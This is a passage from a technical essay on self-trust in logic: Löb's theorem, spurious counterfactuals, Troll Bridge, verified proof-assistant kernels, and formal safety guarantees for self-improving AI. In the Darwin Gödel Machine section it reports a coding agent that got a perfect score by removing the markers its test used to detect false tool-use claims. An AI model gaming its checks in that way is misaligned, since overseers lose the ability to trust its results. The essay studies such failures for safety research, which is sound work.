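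Fallenstein and Soares describe a third possibility, based on an infinite series of sound theories that Fallenstein constructed. Each theory proves the next one sound, but only for Π₁ sentences. "The button gets pressed eventually" isn't a Π₁ sentence, but claims about utility can be if later rewards count for less. The agent can then show that one plan is at least as good as another by comparing their rewards over any number of steps and allowing for the most that all later steps could add. If a reward loses half its value with each step, pressing now is worth 1 and pressing at the next step is worth ½, so a sound theory can't prove that waiting is just as good.

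Removing contraction blocks the PA⋆ derivation at step 3, which merges two uses of "not □S". But in contraction-free arithmetic, induction makes it possible again to use a boxed sentence twice. Łukasiewicz's logic limits contraction for sentences about truth, but its theory of truth is ω-inconsistent. Such a theory can prove that the button gets pressed at some step and also prove, for each particular step, that it isn't pressed at that step.

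### Spurious proofs

An agent can also go wrong in a consistent logic, by reasoning badly about actions it won't take. Suppose the left road leads to $5 and the right road to $10. The agent goes left if it finds a proof of the sentence N, "if I go right, I get nothing". Otherwise, it goes right.

1. Suppose N has a proof. Then the agent goes left.
2. So it doesn't go right. In classical logic, an "if" statement with a false first part is true, so N is true.
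3. The agent's theory can carry out this argument, so it proves "if N has a proof, then N". By Löb's theorem, N has a proof.

The agent finds the proof and goes left, taking the $5. N is true, but only because the agent goes left. Demski's *Spurious Counterfactuals* (2022) applies the term "spurious counterfactuals" to evaluations like N, which make an action look bad and are provable only because they are self-fulfilling.

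Logicians developed relevant logic to avoid inferences like the one in step 2, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relevance Logic* explains. We can't infer from "the agent does not go right" that going right relevantly implies getting nothing. So relevant implication seems to solve the problem.

In Meyer's relevant arithmetic R#, whether "the agent goes left" relevantly implies N, the statement "if the agent goes right, the payoff is 0", depends on how the designer numbers the actions. Suppose the program outputs 1 for left and 2 for right. If its output is 1, then by the axioms for equality, "its output is 2" relevantly implies 1 = 2. In R#, 1 = 2 relevantly implies every equation, because the difference between 1 and 2 divides every number. One of these equations is "the payoff is 0", so with this numbering "the agent goes left" does relevantly imply N. R, the logic underlying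 R#, has the contraction that Löb's proof needs, so if the derivability conditions hold for relevant implication, the spurious proof works again.

The designer can block this route by using 0 for left and 100 for right. The two outputs then give only 0 = 100, which doesn't imply 5 = 0 or 10 = 0. But this safeguard depends on the choice of code numbers, so relevant implication isn't the same as the "if" people use when they compare options.

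A more common remedy is the *chicken rule*, under which an agent that proves it won't take some action immediately takes that action. A consistent agent then can't prove in advance that it will reject an action, so it can't use such a proof to justify the rejection.

### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule leads to a different problem. In *Troll Bridge*, which credits the result to Sam Eisenstat, an agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as having inconsistent logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put is worth 0, and getting blown up is worth −10. In the simplest version, the agent searches for proofs in PA about the payoff of each action and chooses the action with the best proven payoff. It then reasons as follows:

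1. Suppose I cross, and suppose PA proves that crossing gives −10.
2. From my source code, I cross only if PA also proves that crossing gives some better payoff.
3. PA can verify that I cross, so it proves two different payoffs and is inconsistent.
4. So the troll blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
5. Therefore, if PA proves that crossing gives −10, then crossing does give −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing gives −10.

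So the agent stays where it is. Staying may be reasonable for an agent that can't prove its own logic consistent, but the agent is oddly certain that the bridge would explode, when it should at most be unsure.

One commenter finds the reasoning sane, since an agent that crossed would have had to prove its own consistency and would therefore be inconsistent. The reply compares this to a chess player who starts by assuming that only a mad person would make a certain move, and so can't find out whether the move is good. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, which presents an earlier version of the problem, calls the reasoning "causally backwards" because the proof search causes the agent to cross, but the argument starts from the crossing and infers what the search must have found.

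The objection is stronger for an agent that weighs probabilities. Suppose the agent has a chicken rule that makes it cross if it assigns crossing probability 0, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. A similar proof makes the agent certain that the bridge will explode if it crosses. It then refuses to cross even if it would lose only 0.000001 from an explosion and gain 10 from a safe crossing. A version based on logical induction may cross safely for a long time, then discover the proof and stop.

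Ordinary reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards without reasoning about proofs, don't have this problem. If such an agent starts out confident enough that crossing is good, it crosses and keeps crossing.

Relevant implication doesn't prevent the Troll Bridge argument, because the argument never relies on an implication being true just because its "if" part is false. It uses the assumption "I cross" three times: to infer what the agent proved, to show that PA can verify the crossing, and to set off the troll. R allows this because it keeps contraction, the rule that lets an assumption be used more than once. So the argument still works if we can state the agent's code and the troll's behaviour as relevant implications and the derivability conditions hold.

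In R#, the troll's definition of inconsistency needs a small change, from a proof of 0 = 1 to a proof of any false equation. Raising every payoff by 10 makes them 0, 10 and 20, so the conflicting payoffs give 0 = 10 or 0 = 20, and neither implies 0 = 1 in R#. A troll that looks only for a proof of 0 = 1 might therefore not react.

*Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* proposes a logic that restricts how often a premise can be used, which seems to block the three uses of "I cross". But "I cross" means that a proof search succeeds, and arithmetic without contraction still lets us reuse claims of that form. A commenter on the proposal argues that spurious proofs come from using the logical "if" in place of the counterfactual "if", as in "if I went right, I would get $10". This diagnosis seems better, because the agent needs to know what its action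 would cause, whereas classical, relevant and linear implication all describe what follows from a statement.

### Contradictions in a database

Engineers have long built systems that work with contradictory information. Hewitt (2009), in *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs*, defines their aim as "information system performance in the face of continually pervasive inconsistencies", a more modest aim than building an agent that can verify itself.

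One example is *active logic*. *On the reasoning of real-world agents*, by Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues, gives it a formal semantics. The agent keeps a database of beliefs and reasons one step at a time, with a clock that advances at each step. A belief normally carries over to the next step unless the database also contains its negation. Suppose that at step 8 the database contains both "the valve is open" and "the valve is not open". At step 9 the database records that these two beliefs conflicted at step 8, and the agent stops using either as a premise. It can then look for the cause of the conflict.

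Anderson and colleagues explain how an agent with contradictory beliefs can still have a coherent picture of the world by supposing that it may not notice when two beliefs are about the same thing. They label each occurrence of a basic statement as a separate statement. Because no statement then appears twice, all the beliefs can be true at once. When the agent recognises two of these statements as the same, it may discover a contradiction and have to deal with it.

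Active logic makes a version of the cautious action rule computable. The agent checks that its database contains "this action will succeed" and doesn't contain "this action will fail", which is a quick lookup and doesn't require proving that failure is unprovable. But the check covers only what the agent has concluded so far, and the agent may derive "this action will fail" one step after it has acted.

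The semantics also has no way to express trust in a successor. The agent can describe what it believes now or believed earlier, but every statement about what it will believe at a later step counts as false. The language has no "for every" either, so the agent can't state, let alone prove, that a program is safe at every step.

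## Whether enough mathematics is left to verify software and AI systems

To verify a program, an engineer usually has to prove that it finishes and that its result is right, for inputs of any size. Some weakened systems can't prove this even for a very simple loop. The loop below multiplies m by n using only addition:

1. Set total to 0 and i to 0.
2. While i < n, add m to total and add 1 to i.
3. When i < n is false, output total.

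If m is 7 and n is 3, total takes the values 0, 7, 14 and 21.

### What a proof about a loop needs

The usual proof relies on *invariants*, statements that are true at the start and after every pass. Here the invariants are total = m × i and i ≤ n. The table shows which proof steps are available in Willard's self-verifying systems with total addition and in Meyer's relevant arithmetic R#.

| Step | Willard | R# |
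|---|---|---|
| At the start, total = m × i because both sides are 0. | yes | yes |
| Each pass adds m to total and 1 to i, so total = m × i remains true. | yes | yes |
| By induction, total = m × i after any number of passes. | yes | yes |
| When the loop stops, i ≤ n but not i < n. So i = n, and the output is m × n. | yes | no |
| The loop always stops, because n − i falls by 1 with each pass. | no | yes |

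The first four steps show that if the loop stops, its output is m × n. This is a Π₁ sentence, because it says that every completed run has a checkable property, so Willard's systems can adopt it from PA. But they can't prove the last step, that the loop always stops, because this would show that multiplication is total, meaning that every m and n have a product. Without that step, the proof gives little protection, since a loop that runs forever also satisfies "if it stops, its output is right".

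Real computers only handle numbers up to a fixed size. If m and n are below 2³², their product is below 2⁶⁴, and Willard's systems can prove that 2⁶⁴ exists with 64 doublings. Proving that a loop stops is harder, because a theory of arithmetic normally expresses this as "some number codes a complete run". The code for a run of 2³² passes, at 64 bits each, is about 275 billion bits long, and a tableau proof would need roughly one doubling per bit to show that such a number exists. Π₂ lemmas would cut this to about 40 steps, but the consistency statement that Willard's systems can prove doesn't cover proofs that use those lemmas. An engineer could sensibly verify a single pass instead and rely on a separate rule that a countdown always ends, but the theory's proof of its own consistency gives no assurance about that rule.

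The last step works in R#, because R# has total multiplication. The fourth step fails. It infers i = n from "i < n or i = n" and "not i < n", which requires the rule γ, and R# lacks γ. R# can therefore prove only "i = n, or 0 ≠ 0" at that step, and so only that the output is right or 0 ≠ 0.

A programmer can sometimes avoid γ by rewriting the program. If a loop counts n down to 0 and each pass distinguishes n = 0 from n = k + 1, the proof can treat the two cases separately and never has to rule one out. This works for a simple loop, but it doesn't restore the mathematics that some programs depend on. Much cryptographic software, for example, relies on theorems about primes that Weber could derive only in a weaker form.

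Contraction-free arithmetic does better on termination, because the primitive recursive functions that it proves total include multiplication.

### How engineers verify proof checkers

Engineers have mostly kept strong theories and added assumptions where Gödel's theorem requires them. They use *proof assistants*, programs that check proofs written in a formal language. Only the *kernel*, a small part of the program, can certify a theorem. Because a bug in the kernel could cause it to certify a false statement, several groups have used proof assistants to verify kernels, including their own.

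The kernel of the proof assistant HOL Light is about 400 lines of code in the programming language OCaml. Its higher-order logic (HOL) is classical and allows "for every" to range over functions and properties as well as numbers. In 2006 Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of this kernel. Gödel's second theorem prevents HOL from proving its own consistency, so he proved two similar results:

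- Ordinary HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.
- HOL with a new axiom about sets proves that all of HOL is consistent.

Both proofs construct a model. Without the axiom of infinity, every type of object can be a finite set, and all these sets fit inside any infinite set. With the axiom, the model has to contain the natural numbers, the set of all sets of natural numbers, the set of all sets of those, and so on. HOL cannot prove that a large enough collection exists, so Harrison's new axiom states that one does. Standard set theory proves this axiom, so he assumed nothing that most mathematicians would question.

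The first result covers most of the errors that worried him. Almost all implementation bugs in HOL provers had involved renaming variables, and they led to contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity. For example, a function may ignore its input x and return the value of another variable, also called x but of a different type. If a user then makes the two types the same and the prover fails to rename one of the variables, the function returns its input instead.

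A bug in HOL Light could have made it accept a false proof that HOL Light has no bugs. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere would first appear in this proof. Isabelle/HOL, a prover built differently, could also recheck the proof. The proof left out the rules for introducing definitions and some features of OCaml, including one that weakens the protection of the kernel's data.

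*Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, added the rules for definitions and produced a verified kernel in CakeML, a language with a verified compiler. This work led to Candle, a clone of HOL Light. *Candle*, by Abrahamsson, Kumar and colleagues (2025), describes a proof, covering the whole program down to its machine code, that every theorem the program outputs is valid in higher-order logic. According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, the team verified Candle in HOL4, another HOL prover. HOL4 uses essentially the same logic, so it needs an assumption like Harrison's to prove that HOL has a model.

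Milawa, a prover written in Lisp, goes further towards approving its own successors. It starts with a simple checker that accepts only small steps. A user can install a faster checker that accepts larger steps once the current one has accepted a proof that everything the new checker accepts is also provable in the original logic. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because Milawa never has to prove "if A has a proof, then A" for any statement A. It proves only that A has a proof in the original logic, and it is programmed to accept A on that basis.

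According to ACL2's page *MILAWA*, this means that anyone who trusts the kernel can trust the advanced prover. In *The Reflective Milawa Theorem Prover is Sound* (2015), Davis and Myreen used HOL4 to verify the kernel. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound and that the kernel's 1,700 lines of Lisp implement it correctly, then extended the result to the machine code of the Lisp system that runs the kernel. They needed no new axiom because HOL is already stronger than Milawa's logic.

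### Rocq and Lean

In the proof assistant Rocq, formerly Coq, a statement is a type and a proof is a program of that type, so the kernel checks proofs by checking types. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (Sozeau, Forster and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers have found about one critical bug in Coq a year. The MetaCoq project, now MetaRocq, therefore set out to verify a type checker for Coq in Coq.

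The extra assumption here is *strong normalisation*, which means that every program in Coq's language eventually stops, whatever order its steps run in. Strong normalisation implies that Coq is consistent, because a proof of a false statement would be a program that eventually produced a value of a type that has no values. If Coq is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem it can't prove strong normalisation. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues, 2020) explicitly does not claim to prove Coq's consistency. It assumes strong normalisation and uses it to show that the calculations in part of its checker end. The 2020 version also assumed several other properties of Coq's type system. The later paper proves that the checker is complete as well as correct, but it still assumes strong normalisation.

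Lean is a proof assistant with a similar logic and a large library of mathematics called Mathlib. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* presents a checker for Lean written in Lean. The new checker took about 59 minutes to check Mathlib and its dependencies, compared with 45 minutes for the original C++ checker.

Lean lacks strong normalisation, the property that evaluation always ends. Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand found a proof whose evaluation never ends. The Lean4Lean proof checker therefore limits its main functions to 1,000 nested calls and reports an error when it reaches the limit. That has been enough to check all of Mathlib. The limit guarantees that the checker stops, but it may also cause the checker to reject a valid proof.

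By 2026 Carneiro had proved that the main type-checking functions meet their specifications. The proofs did not yet cover inductive types, which include the natural numbers, or the function that adds new definitions and theorems. They also relied on a conjecture that each expression has essentially one type. Carneiro believed he had proved the conjecture in 2019 but later found an error.

Carneiro also showed in 2019 that the previous version of Lean was consistent if ZFC is consistent with any finite number of *inaccessible cardinals*. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove they exist. The proof doesn't apply directly to Lean 4 because of changes in that version. In a January 2026 keynote, Carneiro said that nobody had yet formalised a soundness proof for Lean. MetaRocq has more complete proofs, but it can't yet check Rocq's standard library because it lacks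 two of Rocq's features.

Carneiro found a serious bug in Lean while working on Lean4Lean, when he could not prove that the affected code was correct. Each expression stores a number that shows whether it contains certain variables, and Lean allowed only 20 bits for it. If the number was too large, the program printed an error but continued with the value 0, as if the variables weren't there. A similar fault affected the expressions for Lean's levels of types. A user could prove that two different levels were equal by nesting one of these expressions about 16.8 million layers deep. The developers fixed the bug, but the verification still relies on one unsound assumption about the function that reads the stored number.

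None of these projects needed a weaker logic. Gödel's theorem required an extra assumption for HOL, Rocq and Lean, but most set theorists accept these assumptions about sets. The bugs in variable renaming and stored numbers could occur in a checker for any logic. If engineers switched to one of Willard's systems, they would avoid an assumption few people doubt but lose termination proofs they need every day.

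### From proofs of benefit to tests

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is an agent that uses proofs to decide whether to rewrite itself. According to his *Gödel Machines*, its proof searcher starts with axioms about the machine's hardware, code and utility function, which measures how well the machine is doing. Before the machine rewrites itself, it has to prove that switching now is better than continuing to search for other rewrites, which is why Schmidhuber calls the rewrite globally optimal. The machine may rewrite any part of itself and, according to his *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), may even destroy the proof searcher.

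The Löbian obstacle can keep an agent that reasons in ZFC from approving a successor that a human designer who trusts ZFC can see is harmless. Humans may therefore find a useful rewrite even if none is provably useful, contrary to Schmidhuber's argument in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. His claim about speed-ups is more careful, because it covers only those the machine can prove useful.

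The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, replaces proofs with tests. It keeps an archive of coding agents, each consisting of a language model and the code that directs it. The system repeats these steps:

1. Choose an agent from the archive.
2. Let the agent modify its own code. The language model stays the same.
3. Test the new agent on programming tasks.
4. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code, and otherwise discard it.

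The archive also keeps agents with low scores, because their descendants may be better. The share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which uses problems from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages.

These scores measure only what the tests cover. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues wanted to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they hadn't used. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect such claims. Requiring a proof wouldn't have prevented this, because a Gödel machine whose utility function was the test score could have proved that removing the markers was useful.

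Later systems also rely on tests. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its descendants' performance as well as its own, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a problem. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents can't change how the system chooses parents or maintains the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that in Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, the procedure for modifying agents is itself editable. None of these systems has to prove that its successor's conclusions are true, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't affect them, but they also offer no guarantee beyond their tests.

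### Guarantees for present AI systems

The most ambitious proposal for proofs about AI is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues. They point out that critical infrastructure has to meet high safety standards, and argue that AI systems that are just as critical should meet standards at least as strict. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to show that their system is safe. The proposal has three main parts:

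- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

None of these parts requires the AI system to prove its own consistency. A separate checker such as Candle could check the proof, and people could decide whether to trust the checker's logic. The AI system may write the proof itself, because an independent check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof.

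Finding the right world model and specification is the harder problem. For the controller that jams when two counters match, the specification is a single line, and ordinary arithmetic can model the counters. For an agent that answers a company's email, the specification would have to define what makes a message misleading, and the world model would have to predict how people respond to one. If either is wrong, a valid proof can certify a harmful system. Harrison makes a similar point about ordinary verification in the slides for his 2006 talk, saying that errors in specification and modelling are more likely than a false result from a faulty prover.

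Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that research could plausibly provide such guarantees while keeping AI systems competitive. This seems most realistic where engineers already know how to write the specification. An AI system could write a compiler or an encryption program together with a proof that it is correct, and a verified kernel could check the proof. People would still have to trust the specification, but not the AI system's reasoning.

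AI companies have mostly proposed a less formal approach, the *safety case*, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 (2025) requires the company to review a safety case before releasing a model that has reached certain dangerous capabilities. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of safety cases for advanced AI, cites a template for an *inability argument* about cyberattacks. Such an argument uses test results to show that a model can't do what a serious attack would require. Its main weakness is that the tests may miss something the model can do. Gödel's theorems have no bearing on that problem, and this kind of safety case doesn't need a proof that the model's reasoning is consistent.

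### Successors that nobody reviews

So far, people outside the system have chosen the logic, the checker and the specification. Self-trust would matter more if an agent designed successors faster than people could review them, because the agent's own approval might then be the only check.

A fixed checker could still prevent many problems. Its designers could forbid changes to its small kernel and require every successor to submit its proofs to that kernel. The successors could then become much better at finding proofs without anyone having to trust their reasoning. Milawa's method would even let them install faster checkers.

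This arrangement has two limits. First, the kernel can't check whether the original specification still makes sense in a new situation. If an agent is allowed to revise the specification, people have to trust its judgement as well as its logic. Second, a successor might need a stronger logic, and a proof in the original logic can't in general show that the stronger one is sound.

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) study a formal version of this kind of trust for HOL. They distinguish an *inner* HOL, which the agent reasons about, from the *outer* HOL in which it reasons. They want a reflection principle that lets the agent use results about the inner logic in the outer one, so they assume that HOL has a sufficiently large type. They try to make this assumption match the existence of an inaccessible cardinal.

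An agent would use up one such assumption for each successor, as on the ladder of theories, so a hundred assumptions would last about a hundred generations. That might be enough if each successor worked for years, but not if an agent replaced itself every hour. Writing permission into the agents' rules would avoid the ladder, but only for successors that keep the same rules, and systems like Hyperagents can already edit the procedure they use to change themselves.
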